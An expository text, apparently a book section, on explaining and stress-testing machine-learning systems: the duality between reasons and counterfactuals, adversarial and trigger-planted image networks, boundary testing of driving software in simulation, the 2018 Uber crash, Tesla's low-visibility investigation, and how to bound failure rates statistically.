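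The alarm sounds if the system is armed (*a*) and either the motion sensor (*b*) or the door sensor (*c*) triggers, so its rule is "*a* and (*b* or *c*)". There are two minimal reasons for an alarm, {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*}. Neither can lose a member, because an alarm requires both an armed system and a triggered sensor. There are also two minimal ways to prevent an alarm, {not *a*} and {not *b*, not *c*}. The second needs both conditions because either sensor can set off the alarm when the system is armed.

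Each reason contradicts every way of preventing the alarm:

| Reason for the alarm | Conflict with {not *a*} | Conflict with {not *b*, not *c*} |
|---|---|---|
| {*a*, *b*} | *a* | *b* |
| {*a*, *c*} | *a* | *c* |

Any reason for the alarm to sound must conflict with any way of preventing it. Otherwise, both could hold at once, and the alarm would have to both sound and stay silent.

Each list can also be constructed from the other. A reason must contradict at least one member of every set that prevents the alarm. Contradicting {not *a*} requires *a*, and contradicting {not *b*, not *c*} requires *b* or *c*, so the minimal results are {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*}, the two reasons. In the other direction, a set that prevents the alarm must contradict at least one member of each reason. Contradicting *a* is enough for both reasons and gives {not *a*}. Contradicting *b* in the first and *c* in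 the second gives {not *b*, not *c*}. Contradicting *a* in the first and *c* in the second also prevents the alarm, but {not *a*, not *c*} is not minimal, because {not *a*} is enough. Mathematicians call the members of each list the minimal "hitting sets" of the other.

A user can therefore infer something about the reasons for an alarm from a few successful spoofs. If she finds that disarming the system silences the alarm, she knows that every reason includes *a*, but she does not yet know that *a* alone is insufficient. If she then silences it by covering both sensors, she knows that every reason also includes *b* or *c*, and in this case she has the complete explanation. Until she has found every way to prevent an alarm, she knows only some of the requirements that a reason must meet.

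The lists above cover every possible state of the alarm. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes this result from another duality that concerns a single input. Suppose the system is armed and the motion sensor triggers, but the door sensor does not. The only reason for that alarm is {*a*, *b*}, and changing either *a* or *b* would have prevented it. If both sensors had triggered, changing *b* alone would not have prevented the alarm, which is the same problem as with the red, eight-sided sign.

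For single inputs, *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) states the connection in terms of the number of features changed. If changing some set of features can alter the network's answer, there is an adversarial example that changes no more features than the set contains. Conversely, the features that an adversarial example changes form such a set. "Adversarial example" here means any input with a different answer, even if that answer is correct and the network has therefore not been spoofed.

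*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) addresses a gap between the two kinds of explanation. Knowing that a change to certain features can alter the answer does not identify a change that is guaranteed to alter it. The paper's new explanations specify which features to change, which to hold fixed, and which may then vary freely. For the night with the quiet door, one such explanation would be that if the motion sensor is switched off and the door sensor stays quiet, there will be no alarm, whether or not the system is armed.

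They tested the method on collections of decision trees and on ReLU neural networks, and report that it was efficient enough to be practical. Its explanations generally required no more changes than those from popular programs that return a single altered input, and they guaranteed the new answer for a range of inputs.

The duality is much harder to use with photographs than with alarms. If the features are pixels, a minimal reason could be a list of thousands of exact colour values, which would be correct but useless to a reader. Listing every nearest input with a different answer may also be infeasible, and there can be infinitely many. The duality shows why spoofing can yield explanations, but a person who spoofs an image classifier by hand will see only a small fraction of the minimal reasons or of these inputs.

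### Crafted inputs that expose faults

Researchers who want to diagnose image networks have to find changes that a person can describe. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, did this by altering an image generator's internal representation of a picture instead of the pixels. As a result, the patches they produced tended to contain recognisable shapes and textures rather than noise.

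They used such a patch to form hypotheses about the network. If a patch that makes the network label a picture "fly" resembles an everyday object, the network may associate that object with flies. They tested this guess by pasting an ordinary photograph of the object into another picture and checking whether the label changed as predicted. This test is essential because a person can see a resemblance in a patch that has nothing to do with why the patch works. It provides the same kind of evidence as pasting the source tag onto a car.

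*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) automated the looking and guessing that people had done themselves. Its program uses the network's internal activity to find natural pictures that affect the network much as the computed patches do, then pastes them into other pictures. The program reproduced earlier results of this kind and found hundreds of other easily described weaknesses in an ImageNet classifier.

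It is harder to establish whether such tools find the faults that matter, because nobody has a full list of a network's faults. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, avoided this problem by planting 12 faults themselves. For each one, they trained a network to give a particular wrong answer whenever a picture contained a trigger, which was a patch, a style or a natural object. They then tested which tools helped people discover the triggers.

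They first tried 16 attribution methods on pictures that already contained a trigger, and the maps still often failed to pick it out. In practice the engineer would be worse off, since she would not have such a picture. They also tested seven methods that construct revealing inputs from scratch, and so do not need the right picture beforehand. These could help, but none was dependable. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) used the same test a year later. Its entries set a new record, but reliably helping people to find the planted faults remained difficult.

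Planted faults are a convenient test but perhaps an easy one, because researchers give each fault a single trigger that is easy to describe. The network's own errors may not have such a trigger. Crafted pictures can also expose differences that nobody planted, as they did when Reznik and colleagues compared robust classifiers with people.

### What professionals asked for

In all of this work, researchers do the spoofing. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who use, build, buy or evaluate AI systems and asked what they wanted to know about those systems. The interviews averaged 23 minutes.

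Some interviewees said they preferred to "poke around" in a system and see how it behaved in different situations. One, who sometimes had to present a system's results to a commander, described his approach as "If I change x, what's going to change in the model?" and called it a crude sensitivity analysis. He also compared the system's results with his own, and did not use a tool he could not understand. Eleven of the 18 interviewees said that they or others sometimes needed to seek out technical details for themselves.

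Interviewees were less interested in finished explanations than the researchers had expected. Only three explicitly said they wanted explanations of how the AI worked, and several said they did not need to know. More asked about the data, including what a system had learned from and whether it suited the present task.

Interviewees raised two kinds of contrast: they wanted to know what the system would do with input data of doubtful quality, and how it would handle edge cases. They seldom framed this as "why A and not B?", and wanted to try things out instead. This is close to the 2018 proposal, but without the formal question that the proposal starts from.

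Hoffman and colleagues used the interviews to list what people in each role wanted. Trainers wanted a large collection of edge cases so that they could teach users to notice when a situation was approaching one. Policy makers also wanted demonstrations of edge cases. Developers wanted to change a system's inputs and see the outputs.

System evaluators asked for the following:

- an account of the inputs, the outputs and how they are related
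- information on how the system handles trade-offs in real operation
- help with designing tests of usability and performance, with exact definitions of the proposed measures
- access to the designer, and to the developers when the system does something bizarre
- contact with experienced users, and feedback from prospective ones

The evaluators' list does not include edge cases by name, but an evaluator would find it hard to relate inputs to outputs or design a performance test without them. Half of the list concerns access to people. Spoofing can show an evaluator that a system does something bizarre, but she may still need the developer's help to find out why.

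The interviews are weak evidence for spoofing in particular. The researchers recruited the 18 participants through their own contacts, and 16 were men. All were mid-career or senior and had postgraduate degrees. Many had worked with military systems such as command and control software, but only one is listed as having experience with image recognition. Three of the researchers had also written the 2018 essay, and the team acknowledges that sorting the answers into themes required judgement. Most importantly, the interviews record what people want, and someone can enjoy exploring a system yet come away with a mistaken idea of it.

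### Written explanations of boundary tests

Software testers have long used a similar method called boundary value testing. They look for places where a small change in the input makes a program behave differently, because faults tend to cluster there. A boundary pair is two nearby inputs that produce different behavior, together with their outputs. Evaluators of driving systems look for comparable pairs of scenarios.

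Programs can now find these boundary pairs automatically, but a tester may not see why a pair matters. In *Understanding on the Edge*, Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026) had the language model GPT-4.1 explain 20 pairs in up to 150 characters each. The pairs came from four small functions, which checked email addresses, formatted file sizes, created dates and calculated body mass index. The email function, for example, accepted "a.b@example.com" but rejected the same address with two dots in a row, and the explanation gave the consecutive dots as the cause.

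Twenty-seven software professionals, 14 practitioners and 13 researchers, rated each explanation from 1 to 5 without being told that a language model had written it. The averages were 3.8 for correctness and 3.7 for clarity, completeness and usefulness. Of all the ratings, 63.5% were favourable and 17% unfavourable.

One explanation was false. The pair was the same day in the years 199 and 200, and the outputs were "0199-08-05" and "0200-08-05". According to the explanation, the year in the output grew from three digits to four, but both outputs have four. Participants could check this by reading the two dates printed above the explanation. The median rating for usefulness fell to 2, but the median for correctness was 3, so at least half of the ratings did not mark the explanation as incorrect. Some participants caught the error and explained it in their comments.

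In six follow-up interviews, participants asked for more examples on both sides of each boundary and for links to the standards behind the rules. Akbarova and colleagues also recommend letting users question an explanation and challenge its assumptions. With these changes, users could explore an explanation instead of only reading a finished sentence. One interviewee worried that people might focus on what a tool explained and stop drawing their own conclusions. Hoffman and Mueller's group wanted self-explanation to prevent this habit.

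The four functions follow written rules, so a tester can look up whether an email address may contain two consecutive dots. A neural network has no such rules, and an invented reason for its behaviour would be harder to catch than a miscounted digit. The study also measured opinions of the explanations and had no group that saw only the boundary pairs, so it cannot show whether the explanations helped anyone understand the boundaries or find a fault.

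## Where a driving system begins to fail, and how that point is measured

For a driving system, the two inputs in a boundary pair are roads or traffic scenes, and the outputs are what the car does over many seconds. The car might stay in its lane on one road but leave it on another with a slightly sharper bend. The system's failure boundary, where its behaviour changes from acceptable to unacceptable, lies between the two roads.

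A driving system does not necessarily begin to fail at its classifier's decision boundary. Its network can misread many frames without causing harm. In Wang, Luo and colleagues' tests, the simulated car stopped for altered signs that its detector often missed. A car can also crash even when its network reads every frame correctly. A hard stop from 30 mph takes 15 metres, so the car cannot stop in time for a pedestrian who first comes into view 10 metres ahead, even if it labels her correctly at once.

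Some driving networks output a number instead of a class, so they have no decision boundary. DAVE-2, the network that ThirdEye monitored, outputs a steering angle. If its errors leave the car pointing 2 degrees away from the direction of the lane at 15 mph, the car drifts sideways by about 23 centimetres a second. No single frame looks like a mistake, but after eight seconds without a correction the car is almost two metres off course. Evaluators therefore have to let the system drive, usually in a simulator, and judge the whole drive.

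### Pairs of roads at the frontier

*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) defines a system's frontier of behaviours as a set of boundary pairs, where the system handles only one input in each pair correctly. The paper's program, DeepJanus, searches for pairs spread along the whole frontier.

One testing method starts from roads on which the car stays in its lane, each drawn as a smooth curve through ten control points. It makes two copies of a road, moves a control point in one copy, and has the car drive both in a simulator. Each drive's score is half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the lane's centre. In a lane 4 metres wide, a car that strays at most 1.5 metres from the centre scores 0.5, and one that strays 2.3 metres scores −0.3.

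The program then multiplies the two scores. If both are 0.5, the product is 0.25, and the program favours further changes that bring the product closer to zero. If one is 0.5 and the other −0.3, the product is negative, so the car kept to its lane on only one of the roads and the program has found a boundary pair.

A second measure is higher when a pair differs from the pairs already found and when its two members are similar. Without it, the search could return many versions of the same bend. If a new pair is too similar to a stored one, the program keeps the pair whose members are closer to each other.

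All of this depends on how one measures distance. For roads, Riccio and Tonella used a weighted edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sequence of points and angles into another, as a spelling checker counts the letters that differ between two words. They also tested classifiers of handwritten digits, changing the curves of the pen strokes and measuring distance by the differences between pixel values.

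A failure counts against a system only if the system was supposed to handle the input. The simulations used a speed of 15 mph, for which an American highway design guideline sets a minimum bend radius of 47 feet (14.3 metres). Frontier roads with sharper bends were therefore counted as outside the operating conditions.

The experiment compared two versions of DAVE-2. One had learned from a varied set of roads and the other from a single winding road.

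| Network | Frontier roads that met the guideline | Frontier roads with sharper bends |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on varied roads | 1 | 141 |
| Trained on one road | 56 | 173 |

The better network failed on only one acceptable road, a bend that met the guideline by about 11 centimetres. For the other network, a quarter of the frontier (56 roads) lay inside the operating conditions, and each of these roads is a defect that an engineer can examine.

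The digit classifiers did less well by this standard. One classified 99.11% of ordinary test digits correctly and the other 84.34%. Of 90 misclassified digits from each classifier's frontier, people could still read 69 for the better classifier and 82 for the worse one. So even the better classifier mostly began to fail on digits that people could read, though with less certainty.

Riccio and Tonella also propose comparing systems by the frontier's radius, which is its average distance from a very easy input such as a straight road. A larger radius should mean that the system tolerates stranger inputs before it fails. On the roads where the car left its lane, the radius was 57.2 for the better network and 55.6 for the worse one, a difference that was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Counting the acceptable roads separated the two networks far more clearly.

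A rival tool, DLFuzz, altered the pixels of the digits directly. The distances it found did not distinguish the good classifier from the poor one, probably because even an accurate network has adversarial examples very close to ordinary pictures.

The simulation had only one two-lane road, in clear weather with no other traffic. The guideline checks only how sharp the bends are. DeepJanus samples the frontier, so the better network may fail on more acceptable roads than the one found among 142.

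### Varying one condition at a time

A road with ten control points can cause failures in many ways at once, so a frontier of such roads is hard to summarise. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) vary one measured condition in steps and keep the rest of the scene fixed. They call the result a failure-boundary profile.

In the main example, two parked cars leave a corridor that is tested at 12 widths, from 3.64 metres down to zero. The test car is 1.84 metres wide and needs 2.30 metres once mirrors and clearance are allowed for, so the four widths below 2.30 metres count as blocked. Seven driving systems each made three runs at every width in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

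The profile has two curves, both plotted against the width of a gap. Commitment is the probability that the system attempts the gap, and competence is the probability that it gets through without touching anything. The boundary on each curve is the width at which the probability crosses one half. At widths between the two boundaries, the system usually attempts the gap but usually cannot get through without touching something.

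CARLA's usual driving score doesn't account for whether a car was right to stop. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for collisions and other infractions. A car that correctly stops 40% of the way along the route, with no infractions, scores 40, while one that forces its way through and finishes with a penalty factor of 0.6 scores 60.

In one pair of runs in the fully closed corridor with the same traffic settings, TFv6 stopped and scored 39.1, while BridgeDrive drove on, hit the obstruction and scored 54.5. A single pair is weak evidence because results in CARLA can vary between identical runs. When Bulat and colleagues ran one identical test five times, the score was sometimes 53.7 and sometimes 32.2.

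The averages over all blocked widths are more informative. The table covers six of the seven systems. The "expert" is a rule-based program that reads the positions of objects directly from the simulator.

| System | Attempts the gap from | Passes cleanly from | Stops in 12 blocked runs | Average driving score in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3.14 m | 3.14 m | 12 | 37.8 |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m | 12 | 39.1 |
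| TF++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m | 12 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m | 11 | 39.2 |
| BridgeDrive | every width | 2.90 m | 0 | 36.1 |
| SimLingo | every width | 3.38 m | 0 | 52.2 |

Neither SimLingo nor BridgeDrive ever stopped, but SimLingo got the highest driving score and BridgeDrive got the lowest. In one run, BridgeDrive pushed a parked car 55 metres. The driving score is therefore a poor measure of whether a system stops when it should, although it does not consistently reward driving into the obstruction.

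Bulat and colleagues suggest another summary measure, decision accuracy, which averages how often a system passes cleanly when there is room and how often it stops when there is not. A system that always stops scores 0.50. TFv6 averaged 0.60 and BridgeDrive 0.26 across the corridor and two tests with oncoming traffic.

This average can also mislead. In a test with stacked cartons, a simulated warehouse robot stopped at all 15 blocked gaps but passed cleanly in only 11 of 35 runs at passable ones, so its decision accuracy was (11/35 + 15/15) / 2 = 0.66. After further training, it passed cleanly in all 35 passable runs but drove into the cartons in all 15 blocked ones, which lowered its score to 0.50. Averaged over three kinds of obstacle, its decision accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.50, and only the separate rates for passable and blocked gaps showed that the robot no longer stopped for anything.

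A profile also holds only for the scene it was measured in. Of the six systems, SimLingo needed the widest corridor between parked cars, but between street barriers and a vending machine it passed cleanly down to 2.44 metres, the narrowest of any system tested. TFv6 always stopped at the closed corridor, but when turning left across oncoming traffic, it waited in only 6 of the 29 cases where the gap was too short. The expert waited in 13, and most of the other systems waited in none.

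Sometimes there is no single boundary. With a vending machine and two bins beside the road, TFv6 often did not pass when they barely intruded, but passed every time when they intruded most. The "blocked" label is also a convention, since another system, PlanT 2.0, drove through a 2.07-metre gap three times without touching either car. With only three runs per width, small differences between systems mean little. Nobody has checked whether the same boundaries appear on real vehicles.

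### Crashes that better driving would have prevented

Geometry determines whether a corridor is wide enough, but when other cars are moving, an evaluator also needs to know whether any driver could have avoided the crash. If a truck swerves into a car's path two metres ahead, the evaluator learns almost nothing about the car's software from the collision. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates scenarios in the "boundary band", where a collision is physically avoidable but the system under test still crashes.

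Braking distance sets one physical limit. Suppose a car at 20 metres per second follows another at 10, and both can brake at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop and the front car needs 6.25, so if both brake fully, the gap must be at least 18.75 metres for braking alone to prevent a collision. If the gap is shorter, the rear car might still steer clear, since a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared would move it 2.5 metres to the side in one second. ScenePilot combines such margins into a feasibility score for each moment and treats a negative score as an unavoidable collision.

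A small network, trained as the simulation runs, estimates how close the tested car is to a crash. The program controls a nearby vehicle and learns to raise the risk of a crash. When the scene is infeasible or about to become so, the program learns to restore feasibility instead.

The braking formula assumes that cars react instantly. With a delay of half a second, the rear car in the example travels another 10 metres before it brakes. Only a car with no reaction delay could avoid a crash in some of the band's scenarios, so a crash in one of them is weaker evidence of a fault.

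Across eight kinds of traffic situation, the tested cars crashed in 89.3% of ScenePilot's scenarios and 83.1% of those from the best earlier generator. These rates are high partly because each car had a simple controller that received four numbers, such as its speed and whether a vehicle was in front, and no camera images. On left turns across traffic, a more capable system that used raw sensor data crashed in 16% of ScenePilot's scenarios and 4% of an earlier generator's.

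Ruan and colleagues then trained one of the simple controllers on the scenarios. Its collision rate on routes held back from training fell from 85.4% to 7.2%, compared with 13.4% after training on the earlier generator's scenarios. This supports the idea that many of the crashes were avoidable, since a controller could learn to avoid them. It is little evidence about ordinary traffic, because the test scenes all came from scenario generators.

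### The 2018 crash in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the system's decisions from the vehicle's data. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

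| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
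| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the SUV's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane, fully in its way |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but each time the system gave her a new label, it discarded the record of where she had been. A single position doesn't show movement, so the system could not tell that she was crossing the road. It fell back on what an object with the new label usually does, which for a bicycle in a traffic lane is to travel along it.

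The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. Even that label might not have been enough, because the designers had made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only from the person's observed movement, and only if it kept labelling that person a pedestrian. A wrong label might have done less harm if it had stayed the same, because the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions when the label changed.

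The SUV would have had just enough room to stop if its system had made a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact, when it instead predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. The SUV was travelling at about 20 metres per second. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Under those limits, a full stop takes about 42 metres, which the SUV would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. The crash therefore falls in Ruan and colleagues' boundary band.

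By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to stop within those limits. The system then held back from braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. Even after the delay it did not brake hard, because it was designed to brake hard only when it could avoid a collision completely. Instead, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The SUV was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

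Uber's system also switched off Volvo's emergency braking. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming perfect sensors, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Uber changed its software and told the safety board that the new version would have recognised her and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, as Fortune (2019) reported. If Uber's claim is right, the scene falls within the old system's failure boundary but outside the new one's.

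None of the three meanings of "boundary case" fits the crash well. The changing labels suggest that her image was near a decision boundary, but they could also have come from switching between sensors or from a changing view. Labels without scores are not enough to determine the cause. They also do not show whether the training data included people pushing bicycles across a road at night.

The SUV was well within the system's specified operating conditions. It was on a dry, mapped route that Uber's test fleet had driven about 50,000 times, and Uber allowed testing at night. Its speed was just under the permitted 45 mph, though speed had little to do with the wrong predictions. People do cross roads away from crosswalks, but the designers had not provided for this. In Riccio and Tonella's terms, the frontier, where the system begins to fail, lay well inside the conditions it was supposed to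 handle.

The NTSB named a human failure as the probable cause. Uber relied on an operator in the driver's seat to intervene, but she was looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The board also blamed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of its operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Measuring the failure boundary of the software alone would miss these factors.

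### Fog, glare and a late warning

Poor visibility is a much clearer case of a system at the edge of its operating conditions. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) performs in fog, sun glare and airborne dust. FSD, a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras, should detect when their view is degraded and warn the driver to take over.

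NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD in low visibility in October 2024, after a Tesla using the system killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. It has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not recognise the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before impact. It also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has updated the warning system, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

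Nine incidents do not give a failure rate, because nobody has published how far these cars drove in fog or glare, and NHTSA suspects that Tesla's data missed some crashes. They also do not show how thick fog must be before FSD fails. A failure-boundary profile could help find that point. Evaluators would thicken the fog in steps and plot how often the system detects the vehicle ahead and how often it warns the driver in time. The dangerous range is the fog densities at which both rates are low.

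The investigation was still open in late July 2026. On 2 July, NHTSA had sent Tesla 24 requests for information, including one for records related to an internal document whose title refers to radar, which Tesla began removing from its cars in 2021. Tesla had until 12 August to answer, as the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reported in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). An engineering analysis is the regulator's last step before it closes a case or seeks a recall.

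## How evaluators search for failures

The Tesla incidents came to light only after cars had crashed on public roads. Evaluators try to find such failures beforehand, mostly by searching for examples of them. Proving that a failure cannot happen and estimating how often it will each require different methods.

Evaluators most commonly search in simulation. A program runs a scenario, scores how close the car came to failing, then changes the scenario and runs it again, building on the changes that brought the car closer to failure. The search for boundary pairs also works this way, but most searches only collect failures.

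### Altering scenarios until the car fails

Simulators are slow, so reusing drives that nearly went wrong makes sense. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a program that starts from drives without a collision. It looks for vehicles that came within 10 metres of the car and pedestrians who came within 50, then checks which of them crossed the car's path. For the others, it checks whether a slightly different speed or turn by the car would have brought it within 2 metres of them.

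Foresee ranks these moments by risk and cuts a 6- or 10-second clip around each of the riskiest, up to four per drive. It then alters the road user nearest the car, either by replacing it with another model of the same type, which may be faster, or by changing its steering. It runs four variants of each clip.

Naziri and Stocco tested two driving networks, InterFuser and TransFuser, in the CARLA simulator. They also tried simpler ways of choosing the clips. One used SelfOracle, the monitor for unusual camera images that ThirdEye was compared against. The table gives the average number of collisions over three repeats with 10-second clips.

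| How the program chose the clips | Collisions, InterFuser | Collisions, TransFuser |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33 | 21 |
| SelfOracle | 65 | 23 |
| Any nearby road user, in order of appearance | 30 | 34 |
| Foresee | 94 | 28 |

Across both networks, Foresee found 122 collisions, SelfOracle 88 and random choice 53. Most of Foresee's advantage came from InterFuser. With TransFuser, Foresee found only slightly more collisions than random choice. Picking any nearby road user found more than Foresee did, though it needed 384 clips compared with Foresee's 179.

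To see how much Foresee missed, Naziri and Stocco also made a clip around every second of InterFuser's drives. This produced 233 collisions in 66.5 hours of simulation, while Foresee found 40% as many in 6.4 hours. Foresee finds failures quickly but misses many, even among small changes to drives it has already examined.

Some of the collisions may not be the tested car's fault. The new steering can take any value the simulator accepts, so a neighbouring vehicle may swerve into the car, and Foresee does not check whether the crash was avoidable, as ScenePilot does. Naziri and Stocco also tested Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, and some of those crashes were clearly the car's fault. When another vehicle edged into its lane, Apollo swerved sharply, began to weave, and eventually left the road and hit walls, poles or benches.

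### Searching with the source code at hand

Foresee can be used without knowing how the driving software works inside. For *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) used Apollo's source code to decide what to test. They tested its planner, which chooses the car's path and is conventional code, not a neural network. The planner assigns each moment to one of 14 kinds of scene, such as following a lane or turning right at traffic lights. Kim and colleagues found 80 possible transitions between scenes in the code, including staying in the same scene, and could test 30 of them.

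They combined these transitions with 32 ways another vehicle might get in the way, such as cutting in or braking, to produce 712 starting scenarios. A genetic algorithm then varied the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed, and kept the scenarios with the best scores. The score combined three averages over the drive: the distance to the other vehicle, the car's distance from the centre of its lane, and the angle between the car and the lane.

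Averages of this kind can hide a brief danger. A car that spends one second 1 metre from another vehicle and 59 seconds 30 metres from it has an average distance of 29.5 metres, almost the same as that of a car that stays 30 metres away throughout. Foresee avoids this by examining individual moments.

In 20,635 runs, SafePlanner recorded 520 hazardous behaviours, which Kim and colleagues traced by hand to 15 causes. At most 113 of the 520 were collisions. In the others, the car stood still for too long, did not reach its destination, or failed to make an emergency stop or pull over when told to.

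One cause was Apollo's limit on the distance between lane centres. Apollo allows a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes are no farther apart than half the lanes' combined width plus a margin of 0.3 metres, which comes to 3.8 metres for lanes 3.5 metres wide. In the test the centres were 3.88 metres apart, so the car did not change lanes. It gave the driver no warning, could not make its turn, and stopped.

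Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes, and the resulting failures disappeared without any apparent side effects. This is good evidence that they had diagnosed those four correctly. In a separate comparison that gave each method nine hours, random testing found 4 distinct faults and SafePlanner found 10. SafePlanner found 7 when either its starting scenarios or its genetic algorithm was removed.

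### Dividing the search among several programs

Deciding whether the car did anything wrong can be as hard as finding a difficult scene. A crash is obvious, but people may not agree on how early a car should brake in fog. Metamorphic testing avoids the question by comparing two runs in which the car should behave similarly.

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Gu, Koufos and colleagues, 2026) describes CREAD, a system built around such comparisons. One program uses a language model to write traffic scenes with conditions such as fog, rain or darkness. The simulator runs each scene twice, once with accurate information about the car and its surroundings and once with the kind of errors poor visibility might cause. A second program checks whether the errors made the driving much worse. A third uses the results to choose which scenes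 to develop further, and all three share their findings.

| Version of CREAD | Failures per 100 scenarios, highway | Failures per 100 scenarios, roundabout |
|---|---|---|
| Scene writer alone | 12 | 38 |
| Scene writer and checker, without coordination | 14 | 58 |
| All three programs | 52 | 52 |

With coordination, the system found many more failures on the highway, but on the roundabout the uncoordinated pair found slightly more. The variety of failures was about the same for every version, so the full system's extra failures on the highway were mostly of the same kinds. The driver under test was a simple set of rules in a lightweight simulator, and Gu and colleagues warn against treating its failures as realistic examples of what deployed systems do.

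### The most probable path to failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. A search that rewards only danger can return very unlikely events, such as a pedestrian sprinting straight at a car. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren and colleagues, 2018) applied it to a simulated car approaching pedestrians at a crosswalk.

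At each time step *t*, something happens around the car, which we can call *x*ₜ. A pedestrian may speed up, or a sensor may misjudge her position. A model gives the probability of each such event in the current situation. The objective is then to

maximise *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂) × … × *p*(*x*_T), provided that the run ends in failure.

Suppose one crash requires a single sensor error with a 1% probability, and another requires a pedestrian to hesitate three times, with a 10% probability each time. If everything else is equally likely, the crash with the sensor error is the better answer because it is ten times as likely (0.01 compared with 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

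In practice, programs add the logarithms of the probabilities, which ranks the sequences in the same order as multiplying the probabilities. If a run ends safely, they also subtract a large penalty, which grows with how far the car was from failing and so guides the search toward failures. Koren and colleagues searched with both reinforcement learning and a method that explores a tree of possible events.

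The result depends on the probability model. If the model makes sprinting pedestrians too common, the search will find crashes that involve them. Even with a good model, the most likely crash may be one that no driver could have avoided. Corso and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, therefore added a reward for crashes in which the car broke a rule of safe driving.

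The total probability of failure can also be much higher than the probability of the most likely path to failure. If the most likely path has a probability of one in a million, there might still be a million other paths, each with a probability of one in a hundred million. Together these would make the system fail in 1% of runs.

### Why failures found do not give a failure rate

A better search produces a higher failure rate without any change in the car. About 6.7% of Foresee's runs ended in a collision, compared with 2.9% of the runs around randomly chosen moments. Both figures are for the same two driving networks, so neither can be the rate at which those networks crash. Similarly, the rule-based driver on CREAD's highway failed in 12% or 52% of scenarios, depending on how they were chosen.

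To estimate a failure rate, an evaluator has to draw scenarios at random from the conditions in which the system will be used. Suppose she runs 1,000 independent trials this way and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000. For *p* = 0.3%, this is 0.997^1000, or about 5%. A higher rate would make the result less likely, so she can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%.

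When no trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. A single failure in the 1,000 trials would raise it to about 0.47%.

A bound of 0.3% is weak for a vehicle. If each trial is a minute of driving, the vehicle could still fail every five and a half hours. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far and, strictly speaking, would have to start again after any change to the software.

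Evaluators can test difficult conditions more heavily and still estimate the overall failure rate if they know how common those conditions are. Suppose 1% of driving is in fog, and an evaluator runs 500 trials in fog and 500 in clear weather. The system fails 50 times in fog and never in clear weather. Although 5% of the trials failed, fog contributes only about 1% × 10% = 0.1% to the overall rate. Clear weather is the larger source of uncertainty, because 500 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6%.

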